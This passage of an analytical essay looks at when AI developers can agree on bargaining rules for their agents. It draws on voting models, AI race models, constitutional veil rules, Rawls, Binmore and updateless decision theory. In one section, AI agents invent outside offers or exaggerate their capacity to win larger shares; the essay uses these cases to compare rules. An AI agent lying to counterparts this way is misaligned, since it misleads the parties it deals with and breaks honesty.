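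The rest of the difference comes from the alternative each party has in mind. A power accepts an even split to avoid a contest it might lose, and it will accept quite unfavorable terms for that reason. A developer that rejects the Nash rule is instead comparing it with another agreement that it likes slightly better. If the only alternative were no rule at all, both developers would accept either rule at every value of *p*, even 1, because every share in the table is better than zero. A developer that puts its chance of being uncapped at 0.6 therefore has nearly as much reason as before to want a common rule. But it is now in a game of Bach or Stravinsky over which rule to choose, with about 0.05 units to gain from getting the one it prefers and more than 5 to lose if the two sides fail to agree.

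## Models in which uncertainty blocks agreement or has mixed effects

Most of the models so far support agreeing while positions are unknown, but this ignorance can prevent agreement. A group may reject a rule that most of its members would have supported had they known how it would affect them. In other models, whether ignorance helps or hurts depends on details such as whether the parties can compensate one another.

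### Winners who don't know they will win

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, asked why governments so often fail to adopt policies that would raise total income. They showed that a majority can vote against a policy that would benefit a majority, even if every voter is rational and indifferent to risk. This can happen just because some of the winners can't tell in advance that they will win.

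Suppose five developers vote on a cooperation rule. Two of them know that they will gain 3 units each. Of the other three, one will gain 3 and two will lose 2 each, but none of the three knows who will gain. Each of the three therefore expects to lose a third of a unit, (3 − 2 − 2)/3, and votes no. The rule fails by three votes to two, although three of the five would gain and the total gain is 5. If all five had known their positions, the rule would have passed by three votes to two.

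Uncertainty can also produce the opposite mistake. Suppose one developer knows it will gain 3. Of the other four, one will gain 6 and three will lose 1 each, but none of them knows which will gain. Each of the four expects to gain 0.75, so all five vote for a rule that leaves three of them worse off.

Fernandez and Rodrik give a case of each kind and argue that mistaken rejections last longer than mistaken adoptions. Once a group adopts a rule, its members find out who lost, and a disappointed majority can repeal it. If the group rejects the rule, nobody learns whom it would have favored, so the next vote goes the same way. Voters who foresee a repeal may also refuse to invest in adapting to the rule. Both effects favor the status quo, which for developers means having no common rule. Repeal is not certain, however, because people can move into the activities that a new policy favors and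 then vote to keep it.

Their historical examples are the trade reforms of Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened these economies against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest defender. The pattern fits the model, but it would also appear if the firms that lost from trade had closed, leaving only the winners to represent business.

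### Vetoes and side payments

A majority of AI developers can't make another developer train its agents on a rule, so developers don't decide by majority vote. If all five must consent, the rule in the example fails whether or not they know their positions, because three of them each expect to lose a third of a unit beforehand, and two of them know afterward they will each lose 2 units.

Side payments can get the rule adopted in both cases, but the early deal requires smaller payments. The total gain is 5 units either way. Before positions are known, the two sure winners can pay the other three slightly more than a third of a unit each, about 1 unit in all, and keep about 5 of their 6 units. Afterward, the three winners would have to pay 4 of their 9 units to the two losers.

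Both kinds of payment create a commitment problem. The two developers that turn out to lose would like to withdraw, because they have received a third of a unit for a rule that costs them 2 units. The winners could instead promise to compensate the losers once everyone knows who has lost. But Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the winners may by then be a majority with an incentive to break that promise.

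Requiring everyone's consent has an advantage when the gains to be divided may grow. Under majority rule, a party that waits for a larger surplus may be left out of the majority that later divides it, so the group may settle too soon. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) tested this in the laboratory in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*. Their results supported the theoretical prediction that majority rule can lead groups to settle too soon but unanimity never does.

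### When each side expects to win

The gains from early agreement in the previous section depended on the parties assigning roughly the same odds. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) reviews what happens when they don't, starting with a lawsuit in which a plaintiff claims 100 units and a trial would cost each side 10. If both put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.5, the plaintiff will accept anything above 40 and the defendant will pay up to 60. If the plaintiff puts the chance at 0.7 and the defendant puts it at 0.4, the plaintiff demands at least 60 and the defendant offers at most 50. They cannot settle if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points, which is the total cost of the trial divided by the amount at stake.

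Risk aversion makes a settlement easier to reach, because a party that dislikes gambling will accept less to avoid a trial. In Forethought's contest, two equally confident sides can make a deal as long as each puts its own chance of winning at no more than about 92 percent with logarithmic utility, or about 70 percent with square-root utility. If both sides are risk-neutral, the limit is 50 percent unless the contest would destroy something.

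Two developers choosing between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules can still agree when both are overconfident, but they may agree on the rule that is worse for them. In the ten-unit example with square-root valuations, both prefer Kalai-Smorodinsky if each puts their own chance of being uncapped at 0.6. If the true odds are even, that rule is worth 4.76 units to them, compared with 4.95 under Nash.

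Whether optimism about bargaining power delays agreement can depend on how many rounds of negotiation are allowed. In an example based on Ali (2006), two people divide a dollar that loses 40 percent of its value with each round of delay. Chance decides who makes the offer in each round. Whoever makes the last offer can take everything that is left, since the other person would get nothing by refusing, and each is certain that she will make that offer. With two rounds, each demands at least 60 cents in the first. Their demands add up to more than a dollar, so they wait. With three rounds, they foresee that they would fail to agree in the second, so holding out means waiting for the third, when the dollar will be worth 36 cents. Each is therefore willing to accept 36 cents in the first round, and they agree then.

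In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz proved the general result that two parties agree at once if they will remain optimistic for long enough. Their inflated expectations leave few deals that both would accept, so the right to make an offer is worth little. Optimism about having that right therefore hardly raises the share each expects.

The delays return when there is a deadline or when the parties expect to learn. As a deadline approaches, making the last offer becomes very valuable, and optimistic parties may wait for the chance even if waiting shrinks what they are dividing by about half. If the parties expect evidence about their bargaining power, each expects it to support its own view and change the other side's mind. Both therefore wait, and in Yildiz's model they can lose about 17 percent by doing so.

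Overconfidence is a problem for the argument for agreeing early, because developers expect to keep getting evidence about whose agents are stronger, and overconfident developers will want to wait for it. This kind of overconfidence is common, even among experienced negotiators, and there is no obvious reason to think developers are free of it.

### Joining a climate agreement before or after the science is in

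Each developer decides for itself whether to adopt a rule, much as each country decides whether to join a treaty. Economists have compared climate treaties signed before and after countries learn how much they would benefit from cutting emissions. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that similar countries form coalitions more easily, and that countries are more alike before the uncertainty is resolved. Research that resolves the uncertainty before a treaty is signed could therefore make every country worse off.

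*The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) examines when this is true. In its model, countries first decide whether to join a single coalition and then choose how much to cut emissions. Each country's payoff is a benefit parameter times the total cut by all countries, minus half the square of its own cut. Coalition members maximize their joint payoff, and each outsider maximizes its own. A coalition is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

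Suppose there are three countries with benefit parameters of 1, 2 and 3. Their payoffs work out as follows.

| Benefit parameter | Nobody cooperates | All three join | The country leaves and the other two stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 36 | 22.5 |
| Total | 29 | 54 | 51 |

If no country learns which parameter it has, each acts on the average of 2. It expects 18 from joining and 18 from staying out, and the model assumes that an indifferent country joins, so all three join and the total is 54. If they learn their parameters first, the country with the lowest one leaves, because it would bear a third of the cuts for very little benefit. The other two don't cooperate either, because the middle country gets 9.5 in a coalition of two and 10 when nobody cooperates, so the total falls to 29.

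Transfers remove the damage because the three countries together have 54 and need only 51 to give each what it could get by leaving. The country that benefits most can pay the one that benefits least enough to stay and still do better than by leaving. Fujita extended Na and Shin's model from three countries to any number, allowed side payments, and likewise found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

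Finus and Pintassilgo found that learning helps when there are enough countries and suitable transfers between them. Countries that know their differences then form larger coalitions than countries that don't if there are at least nine of them, and have higher total payoffs if there are at least ten. A coalition of unlike members gains by spreading the cuts more evenly, because each country's costs rise steeply as it cuts more. Without transfers, if there are four or more countries, three cooperate when they don't know their differences, but only the two with the most to gain cooperate after learning them.

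These results apply when countries know the total benefit but not how it will be divided. If countries are uncertain only about a level of benefit common to them all, three join in every case, and learning helps because they can match their cuts to the actual benefit. Kolstad and Ulph's papers of 2008 and 2009 had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about this kind of uncertainty. In their model, each country either cuts emissions or does nothing, and a stable coalition has just enough members to make cutting worthwhile. Learning that the benefits are higher than expected lowers that number, so the treaty loses members when cooperation is most valuable. This effect disappears when countries can choose how much to cut.

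In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, when both the level and the division of benefits are uncertain (probably the usual situation), learning is never harmful if countries can make transfers. Without transfers, learning before joining an agreement gives the worst result when there are fewer than 29 countries and the best when there are 32 or more. There are far fewer than 29 leading AI developers, so the case for agreeing early would be strongest if they could not compensate one another.

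However, the analogy exaggerates the temptation to stay out. A country outside a climate treaty still gets the cleaner air that others pay for, whereas a developer whose agents follow a different cooperation rule loses deals with everyone who has adopted the common one.

### Information in AI races

Knowing one's position can also be harmful in races to build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that gain speed by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

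Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance of capabilities is always safest. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When both capabilities are public, the teams take risks if they are close together, because cutting safety slightly could then decide who wins. Either situation can be the more dangerous one, depending on the numbers, as the last two rows show.

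The assumption that the higher score always wins also matters. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because rivals that are far apart see little point in competing hard. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

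They illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". American officials did not know the true numbers and believed that they were far behind, so they built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. They use the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, as an example of public information intensifying a close race. A few cases chosen to illustrate a model can't establish how often either effect occurs.

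In these race models, each team chooses its safety level without negotiating, so the models describe what happens without an agreement. Ignorance that makes the race safer also makes an agreement less necessary, and it may not help the teams reach one.

Recent work adds the possibility of restraint, which ignorance of a rival's progress can undermine. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is moderate, both can refrain from getting ahead because each knows that the other would respond by racing. That threat weakens if a rival sees a firm's progress only after a lag, when the firm deploys a product. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms'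 top speed and the lag is six months. A firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival can react. Beyond some length of lag, the temptation to race is too great and restraint breaks down. Restraint fails at any lag when the risk is low enough and survives any lag when the risk is high enough.

Faster detection is not always better, though. In an earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can permanently stop development, but each learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Each also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is moderate, quicker detection can at first destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Detection must become faster still before it is worthwhile again to stop first.

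In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when behind and less when ahead, but this result was sensitive to the statistical specification and was not a preregistered hypothesis. Every pair could see who was ahead, so the experiment did not test whether hiding positions would have made participants choose the safe option more often.

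### When the effect changes sign

Fernandez and Rodrik found that uncertainty about who gains can defeat an agreement, while Na and Shin found that it can make one possible. The results differ largely because of how evenly the uncertainty is spread. In Na and Shin's model, all countries start in the same position, but in the five-developer example, two developers already know they will win. The next table starts that example with no developer knowing whether it will win, then identifies the three winners one at a time.

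| Winners identified | What each of the others expects | Majority vote | Payments needed for unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | Passes 5–0 | 0 |
| One | +0.5 | Passes 5–0 | 0 |
| Two | −0.33 | Fails 2–3 | 1 |
| Three | −2 | Passes 3–2 | 4 |

Under majority voting, the rule passes at first, fails as developers learn more, and passes again once they learn more still. If every developer has a veto and none can compensate the others, agreement is possible only in the first two rows. If they can make enforceable payments, the total gain of 5 is enough to secure agreement in every row, and timing affects only how much must be paid. Agreeing early therefore helps most when developers are all about equally ignorant, hold vetoes and have no good way to compensate one another. This advantage can vanish when a few clear winners emerge and the rest infer that their own odds have worsened.

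The developers must also assign similar odds to the outcomes they are uncertain about. If two developers know equally little but each is convinced it will be strong, they may wait for evidence before agreeing on rules.

Developers can find it easier to adopt a rule when they don't know whom it will favor, but the rule is harder to sustain when they don't know whether rivals are following it. These two kinds of uncertainty are difficult to separate in practice, because inspecting a rival's unreleased models to check compliance also reveals how strong the rival is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms commit to revealing their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company. For a cooperation rule, an evaluator could instead report only whether a developer had trained its agents as agreed, so rivals could check compliance without learning much about who was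 ahead.

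## Constitutional design: rules that keep their authors uncertain

If developers find out which of them is stronger before they agree on a cooperation rule, they lose the ignorance that the timing argument depends on. They can recover some of it by changing the kind of rule they negotiate. This idea comes from the study of constitutions, whose drafters usually know their interests quite well but still have to agree on rules for decades of unknown disputes.

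Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked how a self-interested person would choose the rules under which a group makes its later decisions. She can't tell whether she will be on the winning or the losing side of any given issue, so she expects to be on each side some of the time. She therefore has a selfish reason to choose rules that work well for someone in no particular position. Buchanan and Tullock compare her to a player discussing the rules of a game before it starts, when nobody knows which rule will help them in a given round.

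Buchanan and Tullock also list the conditions that must hold before a person would back a rule slanted in her own favor. She must be able to predict which issues will arise and how the generally best rule would settle some of them. She must dislike some of those results and know of another rule that would improve them. She must gain more from the slanted rule on those issues than she loses on all the others. Everyone else must also agree to the slanted rule. Buchanan and Tullock accept that people can often make the predictions, but they doubt that anyone knows enough to weigh the gain against the effects on every other issue. They also think the need for general agreement rules out slanted provisions in any case.

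That last claim depends on the group adopting its constitution unanimously. A veto stops a developer from imposing the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule on a rival whose agent has a cap, but it also lets that developer block the Nash rule, so the two may end up with no rule. Buchanan and Tullock also concede that their reasoning has little relevance to a society with a dominant group that expects to stay dominant. Their reasoning applies again if people move between groups often enough that coalitions don't last.

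Brennan and Buchanan illustrate their veil of uncertainty with a dairy farmer who would fight a cut in milk price supports but might accept a rule against government interference in any price. The cut would almost certainly cost him money, but he would find it much harder to work out how the general rule would affect his wealth.

The ten-unit example, in which the Nash rule favors the capped agent and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule favors the uncapped one, illustrates how many disputes a rule must cover for a developer to accept a loss today. Suppose developer A knows that its agent is uncapped today but is equally likely to be capped or uncapped in each later dispute. With square-root valuations, the Nash rule gives A 0.223 less than the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule today, but an average of 0.043 more in each later dispute. If A values each dispute separately and doesn't discount the future, it prefers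 the Nash rule when the rule will cover at least six later disputes.

If A cares only about its total takings, good and bad luck largely cancel out over a long series, and both rules bring in about 5 units per later dispute. A therefore still prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky because of today's dispute, however many others follow. With twenty later disputes, though, the choice of rule affects only about 1 unit in 107, which is a poor reason to risk having no rule. If A's chance of being uncapped stays above about 0.58, a long series does not make A more willing to accept the Nash rule, because A loses more the longer that rule lasts.

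### Real and imagined ignorance

An essay on the economics website Econlib gives accident liability as Buchanan's standard example of real uncertainty. People know a lot about themselves, but they don't know whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so they could come close to unanimous agreement on who should pay without pretending to know less than they do.

Rawls's imaginary veil hides much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the people behind the veil know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, gender, talents or values, or the history and wealth of their society. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser who knows everyone's desires and circumstances and is unsure only of which person he is.

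Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about how to choose under this ignorance. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being each person, and so picks the rule with the highest average utility. Rawls argued for maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is best. In the ten-unit example with square-root valuations, both methods lead to the Nash rule, because it has the higher average utility and gives the worse-off party 4 units instead of 2.86. The methods lead to different choices if a third rule speeds up deals, so that the agents have 12 units to divide, but splits them 9 and 3. Harsanyi's chooser would take the third rule because average utility rises from 2.22 to 2.37. A chooser using maximin would stay with the Nash rule because the third rule reduces the worse-off party's share from 4 units to 3.

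Rawls did not recommend maximin for most decisions. In one of his examples, a person chooses between a gamble that pays 0 or *n* and a gamble that pays 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 100, a person following maximin gives up a chance at 100 to guarantee at least 0.01. Rawls defended maximin for choosing a society's basic principles because, he argued, people cannot choose again, his principles guarantee everyone an acceptable life, and the alternatives might leave some people with an intolerable one. Harsanyi thought it more rational to assume equal chances even for that choice.

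Most commercial disputes between agents don't meet Rawls's conditions. A developer can tolerate getting 2.86 units instead of 4 and will have other chances to recover the difference, so averaging is the more sensible method. Maximin makes more sense when one side could lose everything. Neither method gives a developer that is already ahead a selfish reason to sign. Rawls meant his thought experiment to clarify people's convictions about justice, and a developer could accept its conclusion and still prefer the rule that pays it more. A developer that is really uncertain about its future disputes does have a selfish reason to sign.

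### Vermeule's veil rules

In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001) looked for provisions of the US Constitution that create this uncertainty for officials. He calls them veil rules. An official usually knows who she is and what she wants, so a veil rule makes it hard for her to tell whether a decision will help her or someone else. The table matches his four main tactics with invented examples of clauses that a cooperation rule might contain.

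| Tactic | Constitutional example | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective effect | Ban on retroactive criminal punishment | The rule governs only negotiations that begin after its adoption. |
| Generality | Ban on laws that punish named people without a trial | The rule covers every developer's agents in all negotiations and names no company, product or industry. |
| Durability | Precedent and the difficult amendment procedure | The rule lasts ten years, and any change needs the consent of four of the five developers. |
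| Delayed commencement | No change in congressional pay until after an election | The rule takes effect two years after its adoption. |

A legislature that can punish past conduct knows whom it is punishing. If it can legislate only for the future, it has to predict who will break the law, and people who know the law can avoid breaking it. Similarly, developers can calculate the shares in a negotiation that is already under way, but they have to guess about next year's. A developer that has already signed up next year's customers, or has tested unreleased agents, can guess much better than its rivals and could press for the rule that favors it in the negotiations it expects.

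Neither prospective effect nor generality is enough on its own to keep a law's authors uncertain about whom it will affect. Vermeule imagines a prospective law that condemns to death anyone named Vermeule who steals in the future, so its authors know exactly whom it threatens. He also imagines a general law that condemns everyone who has stolen in the past. To know that they and their allies are safe, its authors need only check that none of them has ever stolen.

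A well-informed party can get around a generality clause by using a neutral description that only it fits. Suppose a cooperation rule gives a larger share to any agent that can complete a transaction without the other side's data. The rule names nobody, but one developer may know that only its own agents qualify. Some lawyers would test a law by asking whether it singles out a class that nobody can enter or leave. That test would rule out a special share for companies founded before 2020 but not the rule about data, because rivals could in principle build agents that qualify.

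Durable rules can keep the people who write them uncertain, because people know little about the distant future. At the convention that drafted the US Constitution, George Mason told wealthy delegates that they had selfish reasons to protect the poor, since their own descendants would soon be scattered through the lowest classes. Vermeule doubts that durability restrains self-interest very much, and notes that many delegates still bargained for their own states. People discount the future, and they can often predict a rule's immediate effects much better than its later ones.

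Discounting can reverse developer A's choice in the ten-unit example. Suppose A is uncapped today and faces one dispute a year after that at even odds. If A discounts the future by 10 percent a year, the Nash rule's advantage over the next twenty years is worth 0.34 to it, more than the 0.22 it loses today. If A discounts by 20 percent, the advantage is worth only 0.17, even if the rule lasts forever.

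Interpretation can also weaken a durable rule. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to that case. The majority therefore had little need to consider how the same reasoning might affect its preferred candidates later. Future interpreters can also narrow an old decision, and people who expect this have less reason to be moderate now. Republican senators trying a Democratic president might hold back for fear of setting a precedent, but not if they think future Democrats will explain it away. Similarly, a developer could sign a rule for dividing gains and later insist that the rule does not cover its most profitable negotiations because they concern licensing.

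Delaying a rule deals with discounting by excluding the period that people can predict. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a congressional pay raise can't take effect until after the next House election, so members who might lose their seats can't be sure of receiving it. If a cooperation rule starts after today's dispute, A loses nothing today, so it prefers the Nash rule at any discount rate if the odds are even afterward. But if A knows that its agent will be uncapped for the next three years, a two-year delay is too short. To set a long enough delay, the developers would need to know how far ahead the best-informed of them can predict, and that developer has no reason to tell them.

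Vermeule also discusses random selection, which creates uncertainty more directly but hardly appears in American constitutional law. Following the political theorist Jon Elster, he suggests that this is because people are reluctant to admit when reason can't settle a choice. A cooperation rule might choose the arbitrators for each dispute by public lottery from a large panel. Developers then couldn't write the rule with a friendly arbitrator in mind, although a developer that knew how most of the panel thought could still write the rule to suit those views.

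### What the uncertainty costs

These tactics can help after developers have begun to learn their positions, when the timing argument no longer applies. But they also make the rule worse, because a general rule has to be vague about the details of particular markets and a durable one is hard to correct. Vermeule points out that a ten-year delay on all legislation would create enormous uncertainty about who would benefit, but legislators would have written every law in force without knowing what happened in the previous decade.

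Delay is especially harmful if agents need a common rule now, because the harm from even one collapsed negotiation in the meantime could outweigh the benefit of easier agreement on the rule. Developers could adopt an interim rule, but they would have to negotiate it while knowing whom it favored.

Making a rule durable also means deciding how many developers must consent to an amendment. Buchanan and Tullock weigh the harm that a group's decisions do to members who didn't consent against the effort of reaching agreement. If only a few members must consent, the group will often make decisions that harm the others. This harm falls as the required number rises and reaches zero when everyone must agree. The effort of bargaining rises at the same time, steeply near unanimity, when every member can hold out for most of the gain. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two, and a simple majority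 has no special status in the analysis.

They expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and to accept a lower threshold for routine matters. The five developers could likewise require all five to approve a change in how agents divide gains, but only three to approve a change in the format of offers. Requiring unanimity would assure each developer that the others won't rewrite the division rule against it, but would also let the developer favored by the existing division block any correction.

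Vermeule emphasizes a less obvious drawback, the loss of what the framers called "energy". Self-interest gives people a reason to act, so officials who can't tell whether they will benefit from a decision are likely to do less. In his reading, this helps explain why the Constitution imposes many veil rules on Congress, whose activity the framers feared, and few on the president, whom they wanted to be active. The timing argument has the same problem. A developer that doesn't know whether a rule will favor it has little reason to oppose the rule, but also little reason to have its engineers help draft it. All developers have some motive to do the work because they would benefit from a common rule, but each may prefer to leave it to the others.

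Developers can also look for authors who have nothing to gain. Vermeule distinguishes veil rules from conflict-of-interest rules, which make a decision-maker certain that she will not benefit. In 1791, for example, the French assembly drafting a constitution barred its own members from the first legislature elected under it. Developers could have outsiders with no stake in any of their companies draft the rules. Developers' private forecasts would then influence the text less, although each developer would still consult its own forecast before deciding whether to adopt the rules.

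### Conflicts of interest and conflicts of theory

Developers with identical interests could still disagree about which rule to adopt. In *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, Vanberg and Buchanan (1989) separate a person's preference between rules into her interests and her theories about how the rules will work. They argue that the idea of politics as a social contract mainly concerns interests, while that of politics as a dialogue mainly concerns theories. A veil can soften a conflict of interest by hiding who will gain, but it doesn't show how a rule will work in practice.

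Developers who have no idea whose agent will have the cap can still disagree about the rules if they expect different kinds of lies. In the ten-unit example, suppose the uncapped agent falsely claims to have an outside offer of 4. Its share rises from 6 to 7 under the Nash rule, but only from 7.14 to 7.6 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Suppose instead that the capped agent claims it can use 6 units when it can use only 4. Its share rises from 2.86 to 3.75 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Under the Nash rule it receives 5 units but can use only 4, so it gains nothing. A developer that expects agents to invent outside offers therefore has a reason to prefer Kalai-Smorodinsky, while one that expects them to exaggerate their capacity has a reason to prefer the Nash rule.

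Buchanan and Tullock thought that reasonable analysis and discussion should settle such differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Rawls held that even impartial people will go on disagreeing about facts, because their experience differs and human judgment is limited. Developers can run experiments on their agents, so they should be able to resolve more of their disagreements than people drafting a constitution could.

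As developers deploy their agents, they learn which lies are common, which should bring their theories closer together. But they also learn whose agents tend to have caps, which sets their interests further apart. A developer that knows its agent is uncapped then has a motive to believe that invented outside offers are the greater danger, because that belief supports the rule that pays it more. Agreeing early avoids this bias, but developers must then choose a rule when they have the least evidence about how it works. They could get some of that evidence by testing each rule on simulated agents with randomly assigned caps, which would reveal little about whose commercial agents were stronger.

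### Binmore's original position

The game theorist Ken Binmore uses Rawls's original position, the imaginary meeting behind the veil, to explain how people choose among stable outcomes. People who deal with one another repeatedly can sustain many different arrangements, because each can punish the other for departing from the current one. In Binmore's account, fairness norms evolved because they let people settle on one of these arrangements without a fight. People ask what they would have agreed to if they hadn't known which role each would have. The answer helps them only if the threat of punishment could sustain that arrangement.

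Binmore expects the answer to depend on whether an outside authority can enforce the agreement. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, Bach gives the players 4 and 1, while Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Someone with an equal chance of being either player expects 2.5 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky. If an outside authority will hold the players to their agreement, they choose Bach, as Harsanyi's chooser would.

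Without outside enforcement, the player who gets 1 has no reason to respect an imaginary coin toss that went against her. She can insist that they go back behind the veil and toss again. Binmore argues that an agreement can withstand this demand only if both players gain equally, on some shared scale for comparing gains, whichever roles they turn out to have. If the stated payoffs serve as that scale, the players choose Stravinsky. Binmore therefore expects utilitarian agreements where there is outside enforcement and egalitarian ones where there isn't.

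In Binmore's theory, a society's shared history supplies the scale for comparing gains. Agents built by rival companies have no such history, so their developers would have to agree on a scale as well, and any scale would favor somebody.

Agents that can read each other's code may not need an outside authority to enforce an unfavorable coin toss. A developer can publish a program that is bound to accept the result, and others can check the program before they rely on it, but the developer could still replace it after losing. An agent that uses updateless reasoning would have no reason to toss again, because it judges the agreement by how good it looked before the toss.

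## Updateless reasoning: choosing as if one's position were still unknown

Torges, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, wanted developers rather than their agents to choose the rules, because the agents will be more far-sighted and know too much about whom each rule favors. An updateless agent would weaken that reason, since it can know exactly where it stands and still follow the rule it would have chosen before it knew. If developers could build such agents, and could tell that their rivals had built them too, they might not need to agree early.

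The idea grew out of a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tells a woman that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet Omega again, and paying now gains her nothing.

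Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing. In Nesov's problem, she hears about the game only after the coin has landed, so she must decide whether to pay when nothing binds her and she would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way.

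Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *r*, paying is better when 5,000(2*r* − 1) is greater than 50, or when *r* is above 0.505.

Later that year, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described a general procedure, later called updateless decision theory, that recommends paying. The agent regards itself as a program that takes its memories and observations as input and returns an action. It considers every place where that program or an equivalent one is run, and picks the output with the best results across all of them, weighted by the probabilities it started with. In the mugging, the agent's answer determines both what it does when Omega asks for money and what Omega predicts if the coin lands the other way. Answering "pay" costs $100 in the first case and brings $10,000 in the second. The agent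 pays because it still gives both cases their original probabilities, even after learning how the coin landed.

An updateless agent still learns from what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an agent must estimate the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red, and it scores higher for better estimates. The urn starts with five red and five white balls. The best policy is to answer 1/2 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is removed, just as an ordinary agent would. The two kinds of agent act differently only when the response to one observation affects what happens in cases where the agent observes something else.

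### The uncapped agent's choice

In the ten-unit example, an ordinary agent that learns it has no cap presses for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. An updateless agent compares policies that specify what it will do in either position. Suppose both agents start with even odds of being in either position, value money at its square root, and reason so similarly that they will choose the same policy.

| Policy that both agents follow | Uncapped agent gets | Capped agent gets | Expected square root of money |
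|---|---|---|---|
| Nash in either position | 6 | 4 | 2.22 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky in either position | 7.14 | 2.86 | 2.18 |
| The rule that favors oneself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rule that favors the other | 6 | 2.86 | 2.07 |

If each agent insists on the rule that favors it, their demands conflict and both get nothing. If each defers to the other, they leave 1.14 units unclaimed. Both therefore settle on the Nash rule without meeting or promising anything, and the one that turns out to have no cap gives up 1.14 units. Harsanyi's imaginary chooser would also pick the Nash rule, but an updateless agent still acts on that choice after learning who it is.

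This result depends heavily on assuming that both agents will end up with the same policy. An agent gains nothing by being generous when it is uncapped unless its generosity affects how others treat it when it is capped. Omega's prediction creates that link in the mugging, and commercial agents might create it by reading each other's code.

Suppose the uncapped agent chooses the rule, and chooses Nash only if it predicts that its counterpart would have done the same in its place. If these predictions are right with probability *r*, an agent with a policy of choosing Nash loses 0.223 when it is uncapped. When it is capped, the policy raises its chance of getting 4 units instead of 2.86 by 2*r* − 1, and the difference between those amounts is worth 0.310. Choosing Nash is therefore better only if 0.310(2*r* − 1) is greater than 0.223, which requires *r* to be above about 0.86. Omega's predictions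 could be barely better than chance because it offered a hundred times what it asked for. Agents choosing between two reasonable rules have much less to gain from each other's generosity, so they would have to predict each other much more accurately. The best language model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test was right 88 percent of the time when predicting whether strategies would cooperate, but in a much simpler game.

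### Which prior the agent should use

Even with perfect prediction, the agent's choice depends on its prior. An agent with square-root valuations prefers the Nash rule only if its prior probability of being uncapped is below about 0.58. If that probability is 0.7, it chooses Kalai-Smorodinsky and keeps that rule even when it turns out to be the capped party, accepting 2.86 units when it could have argued for 4.

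Now suppose this agent meets one that started with even odds and follows the Nash rule. Each correctly follows the policy that looked best under its own prior, but together they waste some or all of the units. If the agent with the prior of 0.7 is uncapped, it demands 7.14 units and its counterpart demands 4, so both get nothing. If it is capped, it asks for 2.86 and its counterpart asks for 6, so they waste 1.14 units.

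Two agents with the same prior forecast will still prefer different rules unless the forecast is close to even. If their developers would have disagreed about the rule before learning their positions, updateless agents built on the developers' forecasts will disagree about it afterward.

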